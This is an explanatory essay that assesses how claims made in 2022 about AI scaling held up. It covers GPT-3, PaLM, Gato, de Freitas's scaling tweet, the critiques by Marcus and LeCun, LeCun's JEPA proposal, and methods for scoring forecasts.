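# How well the 2022 claims about AI scaling and generalist agents held up

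## What was claimed in 2022, and how a claim is scored

In the spring of 2022, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed publicly about what their methods could achieve. In April alone, Google, OpenAI and DeepMind described systems that wrote text, drew pictures and answered questions about photographs better than earlier systems had. Some researchers inferred that larger systems of the same kind would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Others inferred from the systems' mistakes that the methods were close to their limits. A few made predictions with numbers and dates. Many of the deadlines had passed by December 2026, so these predictions can now be compared with what happened.

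### What the systems were

The systems in dispute were all neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Programmers start with random parameters, run examples through the network, measure how far each output is from the right one, and use an automatic procedure to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a network with many layers this way is called deep learning.

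A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text in pretraining, the first stage of training. A computer generates text with the model by picking a probable next piece, adding it to the text and repeating. This is useful for more than finishing sentences, because the most likely continuation of a question is often an answer. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

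OpenAI's GPT-3 set off the argument. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. They also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, to measure the effect of size. They tested the models by putting a few worked examples before each question, without changing the parameters. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter version was right about half the time and the full GPT-3 was right every time. Few of the answers can have been memorized, because a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems found only 17 of them.

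Scaling meant training a model with more parameters, more data and more computing power. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Error here measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by roughly the same proportion, so the model keeps improving, but each further gain needs a larger increase. The formula didn't predict at what size a model would learn to add, and much of the dispute in 2022 was about how the steady fall in error related to the skills people cared about.

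GPT-3's abilities were uneven. Readers told its short news articles from human ones correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it got only about 10% of five-digit addition problems right, could not spell words backwards, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a refrigerator. It also sometimes contradicted itself in long passages.

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was the largest of the April 2022 systems. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it solved 58% of a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, close to the 60% average for children aged nine to twelve. The prompt contained eight worked examples that showed the intermediate steps. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 with extra training on 7,500 such problems, used with a calculator and a separate program to check answers. PaLM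 could also explain new jokes, though the evidence was a few examples that Google had picked. Across 58 varied language tasks, its scores continued the trend of earlier models, and Narang and Chowdhery concluded that the gains from scale had "not yet plateaued".

Image generation followed a similar pattern. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which works in two stages. One network turns a caption into a numerical summary of a picture, and another turns the summary into the picture. The results could look professional, but the system often mixed up the colours when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and the text on signs in its pictures was gibberish. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the summary records which objects and properties are present but not which property belongs to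 which object, and that it may not record spelling precisely.

Few outsiders could check any of this. On 18 May, OpenAI was only just beginning to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). For an early test, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote fourteen deliberately hard captions and generated ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. The system drew a maple without leaves for a scene set in a New England January, a detail the three had thought it might get wrong. When they asked for an old man talking to his parents, no image showed two people older than he was.

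DeepMind's Flamingo took in images and video and produced text. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (*Flamingo*, 2022) built it by joining a pretrained vision network to a pretrained language model and training only the connecting parts. They tested it on 16 tasks, showing it 32 examples of each. It beat the best specialised systems on six tasks, though those systems had been trained on about a thousand times as many examples. It did not beat them on the other ten, and it sometimes gave answers that had no basis in the picture. Larger versions did better here too.

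These four systems only returned text or an image. In May, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that also played video games and controlled a robot arm, and the argument intensified.

### Three groups of claims

One group expected scale to be enough, or nearly enough. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a workshop on GPT-3, reports that several participants already expected the gains to continue in much larger models. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, put it more strongly in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). "The curves have not bent", he wrote, and made a long list of predictions for the following two years.

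Another group expected scale to fall short. Its best-known member, the psychologist Gary Marcus, named the opposing view "scaling maximalism". In their paper on DALL-E 2, Marcus and colleagues called the images "stunning" but doubted that the system was progress towards the common sense and reliability that a general AI would need.

Some people who built large models also doubted that scaling alone would be enough. Brown and colleagues, who had just shown what size could do, wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", referring to training on next-word prediction alone. They suggested adding images, or reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful outcomes instead of having it copy examples. Whether a model with these additions counts as a success for scaling depends on exactly what someone claimed about scaling, and people were often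 careless about that.

The remaining group made forecasts with numbers and dates. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a contest in 2021 in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. A larger tournament in 2022 compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. We can learn less about the nature of intelligence from such forecasts than the other two groups wanted to know, but they are much easier to score.

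### Scoring a claim

To be scored, a claim needs exact words, the date it was made, a deadline, and a test that both sides could apply. Public predictions often lack most of these. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained of pundits who offer vivid scenarios with no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Vague words like "may" and "possible" also make claims hard to score. In a survey of 1,700 people, quoted in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, most took a "real possibility" to mean anything from about 20% to about 80%.

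A claim such as "Larger models will soon truly understand language" (an invented example) can't be settled, because it has no date and no test for true understanding. A believer can point to PaLM's explanations of jokes, and a doubter can point to GPT-3's mistake about cheese.

Another example is "By 31 December 2024 an AI system will answer at least 80% of the 500 questions in a named school chemistry test, without human help." Someone who knows nothing about AI could score this one, and it can receive any of four verdicts.

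| Verdict | When it applies | In the chemistry example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Events matched the claim's words by its deadline | A system scores 83% in March 2024 |
| Partly held | The claim had several parts and only some came true | The claim also promised a cost below one cent per question, and the system that scores 83% costs more |
| Failed | The deadline passed without the promised event, or an event that the claim ruled out took place | The best score at the end of 2024 is 74%, even if another system reaches 81% in February 2025 |
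| Open | The deadline lies ahead, or nobody can apply the test | The publisher withdraws the questions before anyone has tried them |

Even careful forecasts are often scored "open". Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions about AI progress that it had commissioned in 2019, some with horizons of more than six years, and found that 69 had an unambiguous answer by June 2023. Sometimes the measure a question depends on is discontinued. One question in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

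The standard used to score a claim can determine whether it held up. A prediction that DALL-E 2 would "handle" the fourteen captions would be right for five of them if one good image in ten is enough, but for none if all ten must be right. Marcus and colleagues noted that the easier standard suits a graphic artist, who can throw away the failures, but that AI in safety-critical work has to meet a much higher one. A fair scorer takes the standard from the claim rather than choosing one after seeing the results.

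The same goes for the wording, and people grading their own predictions can easily be too lenient. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a blogger gave an A+ to the prediction that by 2023 AI could write a book with a mostly consistent plot from about a page of prompting. The evidence was a novella said to be at least 95% written by ChatGPT. A reader objected that a human author had guided the text at length over several months. The prediction was for about a page of prompting, so the novella did not meet it.

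Deadlines also need to be exact to the day. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. It was 50.3%, and *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) notes that the result came out that same day. If the researchers had published a day later, the same forecast would have looked much better. A phrase like "by 2029" is too vague, since it can mean the first day of that year or the last.

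### Two traps

A single demonstration of X can refute the claim "AI will not do X by the end of 2029" at any time, but the claim can be confirmed only once 2029 is over. The claim that AI will do X by then can be confirmed early but refuted only after the deadline. A count taken halfway is therefore unfair to sceptics. If a sceptic made ten claims of the first kind in 2022 and events had refuted three by December 2026, the count would be three failed, seven open and none held, although the sceptic might still turn out to be right on seven of the ten.

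Enthusiasts make claims of this form too, and Branwen's essay contains examples of both outcomes. He predicted that for the next two years the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and its rivals hurried to follow, so the prediction failed long before the two years were up. Branwen later called it "the most important wrong prediction" on his list. He also predicted "no major progress in self-driving cars" over the same period. That claim could not be scored as correct until May 2024, and even then someone would have had to decide what "major" meant.

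A single outcome cannot show whether a probability forecast was good. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a forecast that put the chance of a court upholding a law at 25%. The court upheld it, and the journalist David Leonhardt declared the forecast "wrong", but things with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. A scorer can judge probabilities over many questions by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), then averaging the squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% four times and sees the event happen three times scores about 0.19, even though one of the four forecasts looks like a mistake on its own.

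## The case for scale: Gato and "the game is over"

The best-known claim for scale in 2022 was a tweet about Gato. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) reported that Gato could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with one set of parameters. Researchers had usually trained a separate model for each such task. Within days Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project at DeepMind, wrote "The Game is Over!" and said that reaching AGI was now about scale. How far Gato supported his claim depends on details of the experiments that he didn't mention in the tweet.

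### How Gato worked

Gato is a generalist agent, a single trained system that handles many kinds of input and also acts. Reed and colleagues built it much like a language model, which reads and predicts tokens (pieces of text stored as whole numbers). They put Gato's other inputs and its actions into the same form.

Each word or piece of a word became a number from 0 to 31,999. A button press on a games controller became a number from 0 to 1,023. A joint torque, the turning force a motor applies to a robot's joint, can have any value in a range, so the team divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and added 32,000 to the bin number. A torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665, counting from 0, and becomes token 32,665. The team cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small extra network converted each square into the same internal form as the other tokens.

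A recording of a game or a robot then became one long sequence: what the agent observed, a separator, what it did, what it observed next, and so on. The main part of Gato is a transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 also uses. It takes in up to 1,024 tokens and gives a probability for every possible next one. Training shifts the parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

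loss = − Σ m(l) × log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the positions l in the sequence. The factor m(l) is 1 where the token is text or an action, and 0 where it is part of an image or another observation. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the action the recorded agent took, that token adds 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Gato therefore learned to continue text and copy actions, but not to predict what it would observe next.

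Gato learned by imitating recorded behavior, without being rewarded for winning. Most of the recordings came from specialist agents that had each learned one game or a small family of tasks by reinforcement learning. The team kept the episodes in which a specialist scored at least 80% of its best sustained level. Recordings from 596 control tasks (games, simulated bodies and robot arms) made up 85% of the training examples, and text and captioned images made up the rest.

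To run Gato on a task, an operator first gives it the start of a successful demonstration, because many tasks look alike and nothing else identifies which one to do. Gato then receives the current observation and produces an action token by token. A program converts the tokens into a button press or a torque and applies it to the game or robot, and the cycle repeats.

Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 and less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Reed and colleagues chose this size for speed, because the robot arm needed a new command 20 times a second, and even this network was slightly too slow. Gato's weaknesses could therefore be due to the method or to the network's small size, and the two sides of the 2022 argument disagreed about which.

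### Results on familiar tasks

Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist that Gato had copied. Gato exceeded 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks, or about three-quarters. The 604 include eight collections of text and images that have no such score, but excluding them barely changes the share.

The count also depends on how the team divided the tasks. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 were levels of DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world for testing navigation. Gato averaged 91% of the specialist's score on those levels, but 31% on the 51 standard Atari games and 26% on simulated bodies that it had to control from images alone. A tally that gave each family of tasks equal weight would have looked less impressive.

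Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. The team also trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and that network did so in 44. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the training recordings were themselves worse than people. Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger Gato might close the gap between the generalist and the specialist. Gato may also have seen too little Atari data, since the 51 games made up less than a tenth of its training examples.

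Gato did better with the robot arm. When it had to stack blocks of shapes that were not in its training data, it succeeded about as often as an earlier system that only stacked blocks. Reed and colleagues called its conversational replies often superficial or factually wrong, and Science Times noted that it had named Marseille as the capital of France.

The evidence on scale came from three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After training on the same amount of data, each larger version had a clearly higher average score. Language models had already shown this pattern, and Gato showed it in a system that acts. But there were only three sizes, the largest was just fifteen times the size of the smallest, and the scores covered tasks that all three had trained on.

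### Results on new tasks

A system that copies 600 specialists is useful, but the hope for a generalist was transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another. Reed and colleagues wanted to show Gato a demonstration of a new task and have it continue from there, as GPT-3 did with a few worked examples. But a single image could take up more than a hundred of the 1,024 tokens, so only a few moments of a demonstration fitted, and in early tests on new tasks a demonstration made little difference to Gato's performance. The team instead used fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of recordings of the new task.

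Gato's most striking result came from a real robot. Its original stacking data showed only a red block going onto a blue one. To teach it to stack blue on green, the team spent two hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

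The gap shows that earlier training helped a great deal, but not that Atari or English text contributed, because that training also included hundreds of thousands of recordings of the same kind of arm stacking blocks. To separate these influences, the team kept four tasks out of the training data and compared several versions of the 364-million-parameter network. One had been trained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks from the same family as the new task, one only on text and images, and one not at all.

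| New task | Training on everything | Training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a small margin | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in order in DeepMind Lab | No better than training on DeepMind Lab alone | Some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

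Training on all the data gave the best results on two of the four tasks, but much of the benefit came from related tasks. Text and images, which were supposed to connect the different tasks, hurt performance on the assembly task. Reed and colleagues suggested that transfer to boxing failed because its images look so unlike the rest of the data. In a further test with the simulated stacking robot, a version trained only on stacking adapted better than the full Gato. They concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it controlled a robot.

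One result on new tasks did favour scale. In simulated stacking, the larger versions generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt.

### The objection from the nearest specialist

The Next Web compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, and called it a bundle of narrow models. That description is wrong, because Gato is one network that uses the same parameters for every task. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* treats this sharing as the real achievement. It accepts that Gato passed the test its makers had set, but doubts that this said much about AGI. The console comparison still raises a fair question about what benefit the sharing brought.

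Some machine-learning practitioners made the point more precisely. Before DeepMind could train Gato, it had to train the specialists that Gato learned to copy. Anyone who had those specialists and wanted to solve a new task could fine-tune the one whose task was most similar. They wouldn't need to train Gato, and the specialist would usually be a smaller network that needed less compute. Gato would be worth having only if it learned the new task better, or from fewer demonstrations, than that specialist did.

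Reed and colleagues never compared Gato with that alternative. Their baseline for the blue-on-green task was trained from scratch. The closest comparison they ran used a version of Gato trained on a single family of tasks. It outperformed the full model on simulated stacking, did slightly worse on assembly, and matched it on collecting apples.

Defenders of Gato replied that a suitable specialist isn't always available. Photographs and web pages don't come from a specialist agent. Some recordings come from people, and others from programs that can't work outside a simulator. For example, Gato's data for BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles, came from a program that had information a player would not have. These are good reasons to want a system that can learn from any recording, but they are not evidence that Gato was a better starting point when a specialist did exist. The defenders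 mainly hoped that transfer between distant tasks would appear in a larger network, and the 2022 experiments could not settle whether it would.

### What the claims were

Reed and colleagues hypothesized that one agent could become capable at a large number of tasks, and that it could then learn still more tasks from little extra data. They expected to get there by increasing data, computing power and parameters while widening the range of training tasks, "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest", where an embodiment is a body, such as a particular robot. They concluded that scaling up the same basic approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent", but they did not predict AGI or give a date.

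De Freitas went further on 14 May 2022, when he replied on Twitter to an opinion article in The Next Web that had argued that people alive today would not see AGI. The Next Web printed his posts in full. He introduced the famous lines, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", with the words "My opinion". He then listed what remained to be done, ending the list with an ellipsis. The models had to become bigger, but also safer, more efficient with computing power and faster at producing output. They also needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output) and "INNOVATIVE DATA".

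In the next post he wrote, "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He called for research on these problems, citing S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, as an example. He said "philosophy about symbols" was not needed because large networks could create and use symbols without help. This was aimed at researchers who wanted to build explicit rules or logic into AI systems.

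De Freitas did not say in the posts that making Gato bigger would be enough. He called memory and data "scaling challenges", but someone else could call a new kind of memory a new idea. The broad wording makes his claim more plausible and harder to refute, since almost any advance in deep learning could count as progress on one of the challenges he listed.

People who quoted de Freitas tended to shorten his list. Gary Marcus, writing in Fortune (2025), cut the quotation after "compute efficient", replaced the rest with "[etc]", and described the underlying premise as AGI from "simply adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that train the models). He had been more careful in 2022, when he admitted that his label "Scaling-Uber-Alles" was not entirely fair and that de Freitas knew size alone was not enough. In a later newsletter, Marcus summarized the disagreement better, saying he disagreed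 with de Freitas's view that AGI could come without a fundamental new innovation.

De Freitas has said little publicly since then to clarify his view. Science Times reported at the time that he accepted that AI was still far from passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. According to Marcus, he never answered the criticisms. By January 2025 he was a vice president at Microsoft, working on systems that interpret and generate images, films and games. In an interview, Microsoft AI's *Nando de Freitas* (2025), he called AI "the most transformative thing that humanity has experienced since language", but he did not mention scaling or his earlier posts. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, one of his co-authors on Gato, later said on a company podcast that just building larger models was no longer enough.

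### The strongest argument for scale in 2022

The tweet had a better argument behind it, which began with the record of earlier models. GPT-3 and PaLM each used much the same method as their predecessors at a larger size, and each gained abilities that those predecessors lacked. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that many researchers had found GPT-3 disappointing at first, because a network a hundred times the size of GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Two years later, he complained, the same people found it obvious that larger models were better. He also listed ingenious methods that larger standard models had made pointless, such as programs that searched automatically for better network designs. Researchers had spent years on these programs, but scaling up an ordinary design had worked better.

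The history of AI also gave a reason to expect further gains from scale. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of research that general methods that use computing power are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build in expert knowledge, but methods based on search or learning overtook theirs and kept improving as computing became cheaper. Sutton thought the lesson was bitter because people like to see their own understanding of a problem used in the solution. He concluded that researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and should build in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

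Gato seemed to extend this pattern from text to action. It used almost no task-specific machinery, and it improved with size. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* links de Freitas's confidence to this improvement: if three small versions showed a clear trend, and language models had made large gains at hundreds of billions of parameters, it was reasonable to hope that Gato would too.

Branwen also had an explanation for the weak transfer. Early in training, a language model improves most by memorizing common facts and phrases, because these help it predict nearly every sentence. Reasoning helps only occasionally, so the model learns it late, after the easier gains have run out. Gato had hundreds of tasks to memorize and only a small network. On this account, it would discover general strategies only at a much larger size, so its failure at boxing was weak evidence of what a bigger version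 could do. GPT-2 was about as large as Gato, and few people would have guessed GPT-3's abilities from it.

This is the best reply to Gato's poor results, but it can excuse almost any failure, since one can always claim that a disappointing model was too small. Branwen did not overstate the argument. He wrote that a successor "may or may not show emergence or remarkable generalization", and allowed that scaling might finally disappoint over the next two years.

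The argument had two more weaknesses. One was a shortage of control data, which more computing power alone would not have solved. Anyone can collect text from the web cheaply, but recordings of actions require a trained agent or a person with a controller. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no web-scale collection of control data existed, and they hoped to use online videos, games and recordings of human drivers.

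The other weakness is that Sutton's history favours general methods but doesn't show which one will win. Someone can accept all of it and still think Gato's method, copying recorded behaviour, is the wrong one. Sutton himself seems to think something similar. He has since co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his opinion that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

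People also meant different things by "scale". Branwen predicted that parameter counts would stop growing and that PaLM would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter at every step. New scaling laws from DeepMind had shown that existing models were too large for the amount of data they had trained on. He expected the next gains to come from more data and better-trained models of about the same size. Someone who took scaling to mean only bigger networks would have counted this as a defeat for scaling.

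### Claims that can be scored

The case for scale combines several claims that can succeed or fail separately.

| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on all tasks, including dialogue, will rise with parameters, data and computing power | Reed and colleagues | Larger models with more data stop improving |
| One broadly trained network can learn many further tasks from little data | Reed and colleagues | Fine-tuning the nearest specialist works as well with the same demonstrations |
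| Scaling up Gato's basic approach can produce a useful general-purpose agent | Reed and colleagues | Such agents appear only when developers use a different approach |
| Large networks need no built-in symbols | De Freitas | The best systems for important tasks depend on built-in rules or logic |
| AGI needs no fundamental new idea | De Freitas, as Marcus reads him | AGI depends on an advance that both sides regard as new |
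| Solving the listed problems will deliver AGI | De Freitas | Researchers solve them all and AGI does not follow |

None of these claims came with a deadline. The claims in the upper rows can still be compared with later systems, because they describe things that researchers can measure or build. The claim in the last row is open and could remain so indefinitely, because De Freitas did not define AGI and there is no agreed point at which the problems on his list would count as solved. The claim in the row above it depends on what people accept as a fundamental idea, which was already in dispute in 2022.

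By the time the tweet appeared, Gato had confirmed a narrower claim, that a single network can learn hundreds of different control tasks to at least half the level of a specialist. Whether it can then learn many more tasks from little data was much less certain, because the evidence consisted of four held-out tasks and some work with coloured blocks.

In mid-2022, Branwen wrote that within two years a "Gato2" should be able to control robots, write code, chat, generate images, fill out web forms and play games. He later wrote that the success of ChatGPT led Google to merge its two AI laboratories and put DeepMind to work on a competing language model, Gemini, which ended the Gato research. His prediction remains open because DeepMind did not build a Gato2.

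## The case that scale would not be enough

Gary Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the magazine Nautilus published on 10 March 2022, two months before the tweet about Gato. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also believed that scale alone would not produce human-level AI. But their reasons differed enough that some discoveries could prove one man right and the other wrong.

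### Marcus's argument

The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, and Marcus argued that guessing words is not the same as comprehension. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3's continuation was fluent, but it had the person drink the harmless mixture and die.

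This is a gap in the argument for scale, but understanding may still improve as prediction does. A model that can work out the answer to a puzzle will be better at guessing the words that come after "the answer is". LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher in his laboratory, accepted in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that training on prediction forces a model to learn how to explain jokes and solve word problems.

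Marcus also pointed out that scaling laws are only observations. He compared them to Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He was right that a trend can end, but knowing that is not enough to predict when. Someone who had made the same point about Moore's law in 1975 would have waited decades to see the slowdown.

Marcus cited DeepMind's tests of models larger than GPT-3 as evidence that the slowdown might have begun. In those tests, scaling had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and avoiding toxic language. He also cited a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. A month later, PaLM's results in grade-school mathematics weakened the evidence on reasoning. But PaLM's prompts included worked solutions, so the change in results could not be credited to size alone.

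Marcus also thought that deep learning was prone to errors in unusual situations, because it works by similarity to past examples and those situations have few similar examples. A Tesla in its self-driving mode had failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, and an image classifier had labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. Such errors don't matter much when a phone is sorting holiday photographs, but they do in a car or a hospital.

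His remedy was symbol manipulation, which is how ordinary software works. A program stores information as symbols, codes that stand for things, and applies rules to them. Given the rule x = y + 2 and y = 12, it substitutes 12 for y and gets 14. The rule works equally well for a number nobody has used before. A neural network that has learned addition from examples is not guaranteed to work on new numbers, and GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong.

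Marcus's main example was NetHack, a 1987 game that builds a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the layout. In a competition at the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. This was good evidence about the methods of 2021 but weaker evidence about the future, since Sutton's history of AI includes many hand-built programs that learning systems later overtook. Browning and LeCun wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022) that it was "too soon to tell" whether complex games required handcrafted knowledge.

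Marcus wanted hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logic. He did not want to go back to purely symbolic systems, which had done badly at recognising images and speech. He argued that a hybrid could use the knowledge people have written down, and that engineers can check symbolic programs by formal proof, as they do with microprocessors. His examples of success were AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has some knowledge of three-dimensional structure built in.

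### The title and the text

Browning and LeCun thought Marcus was claiming that deep learning was "incapable of further progress". Marcus denied this in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), saying that deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning and compositionality (working out what a whole sentence or scene means from its parts and how they fit together).

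The text of the essay supports him. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was "perhaps" close to diminishing returns. He also said he felt optimistic about AI for the first time in 40 years, because interest in hybrids was growing. The title makes a much stronger claim, that deep learning is hitting a wall now.

The verdict depends on whether Marcus's title or his text is judged. The next large advance in language models would count against the title, but the claims in the text hedged with "may" and "perhaps" are compatible with any outcome. His firmest claim in the text, that trustworthy AI will need more than deep learning, had no deadline. He gave more specific tests later in 2022, including a list of five tasks and three predicted failures.

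### LeCun's reply to the Gato debate

LeCun joined the argument in a Facebook post on 17 May 2022, three days after de Freitas declared the game over. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces the post in full. LeCun rejected the term AGI, because even humans are specialised, and preferred "human-level AI". He thought scaling up was "necessary but not sufficient", since some fundamental concepts were missing. A few of these might be "around the corner", but nobody knew how many the field would need, so he concluded that nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take.

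He said machines still had to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do. They also had to learn to predict the effects of their actions, cope with a world that is only partly predictable, and plan by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. He wanted all this to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the usual way of training neural networks. Choe agreed with most of these requirements but not with the one about gradients, pointing out that evolution had produced intelligence without them.

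The following month LeCun published a detailed plan, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It begins by noting that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down for a bend. LeCun argued that the teenager already has a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and can foresee that the car would skid if it took the bend too fast. Babies acquire much of this knowledge in their first year, mostly by watching.

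### Why he doubted token prediction

LeCun had two main objections to systems such as GPT-3 and Gato. One was that predicting tokens suits text but not video. A language model assigns a probability to each entry in a list of perhaps 50,000 possible next words. Nobody can make such a list for images because there are too many possible images. Even for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, the number of possible pictures has about 24,000 digits.

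A developer can get around this by training a model to predict a picture one small piece at a time. LeCun thought the model would then waste most of its resources on unpredictable, irrelevant details, such as the ripples on a pond beside the road. He had once favoured training systems to predict video in full, but told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun* (2022), that attempts to train on images the way language models train on text had been "a complete failure". His argument is a good reason to expect such training to be inefficient, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way can't learn how the world works.

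LeCun's other objection was about reasoning. He argued that a model that produces its answer directly cannot consider several interpretations of a situation or search for the best series of actions. He also wrote that giving such a model a new goal while it runs is "essentially impossible". He used "goal" to mean a measurable objective that the system tries to satisfy by comparing possible plans. If an instruction in a prompt also counts as a goal, his claim was too strong even in 2022. A model that writes out intermediate steps, as PaLM did, could at least in principle try one approach, notice a mistake and start again.

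He and Browning argued more broadly in *AI and the limits of language* that much of what people know, such as how to surf or how an irregular object is shaped, is hard to put into words, and that readers understand a text only because they already know the world it describes. They concluded, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". This claim is limited to systems trained only on language, so a capable system that had also trained on images or video would not refute it.

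### The world-model proposal

The centrepiece of LeCun's plan was the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. His example was a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. Let x be the part before the fork and y the part after it. One network turns x into a list of numbers, s(x), and another turns y into s(y). These lists might record the car's position and speed and leave out the trees. A third network, the predictor, then estimates s(y) from s(x) and an extra variable z, which stands for whatever x doesn't reveal. Here that is whether the car goes left or right. LeCun called the remaining mismatch the energy:

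energy(x, y) = the smallest value of D(s(y), Pred(s(x), z)) over all allowed z

D is the distance between the actual summary and the predicted one, so a low energy means y is a plausible continuation of x.

Suppose s(y) is only the car's sideways position in metres and D is the squared difference. The predictor gives −10 when z means "left" and +10 when z means "right". If the car ends up at −9, the two values of D are 1 and 361, so the energy is the smaller, 1. If the car ends up at 0, on the grass between the two roads, the energy is 100. A predictor without z could give only one answer. If half the cars in its training videos went each way, it would minimize its average squared error by always predicting 0, where no car goes.

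If JEPA were trained only to reduce the energy, its two summarising networks could reach zero by producing the same numbers for every video, without learning anything. LeCun therefore wanted training to make each summary contain as much information as possible about its video. Training also had to limit the information in z, because otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from it. He told ZDNET that researchers could only approximate these amounts of information.

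JEPA was to be the world model inside a larger agent, which would choose its actions as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states, using some built-in drives and a learned estimate of later costs.
5. The actor adjusts the series to lower the cost, carries out the first action, and the cycle begins again.

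Engineers have controlled machines in a similar way since the 1950s, usually with equations they wrote themselves. LeCun wanted the agent to learn its model by observation. Gato, by contrast, copied recorded actions without predicting their results.

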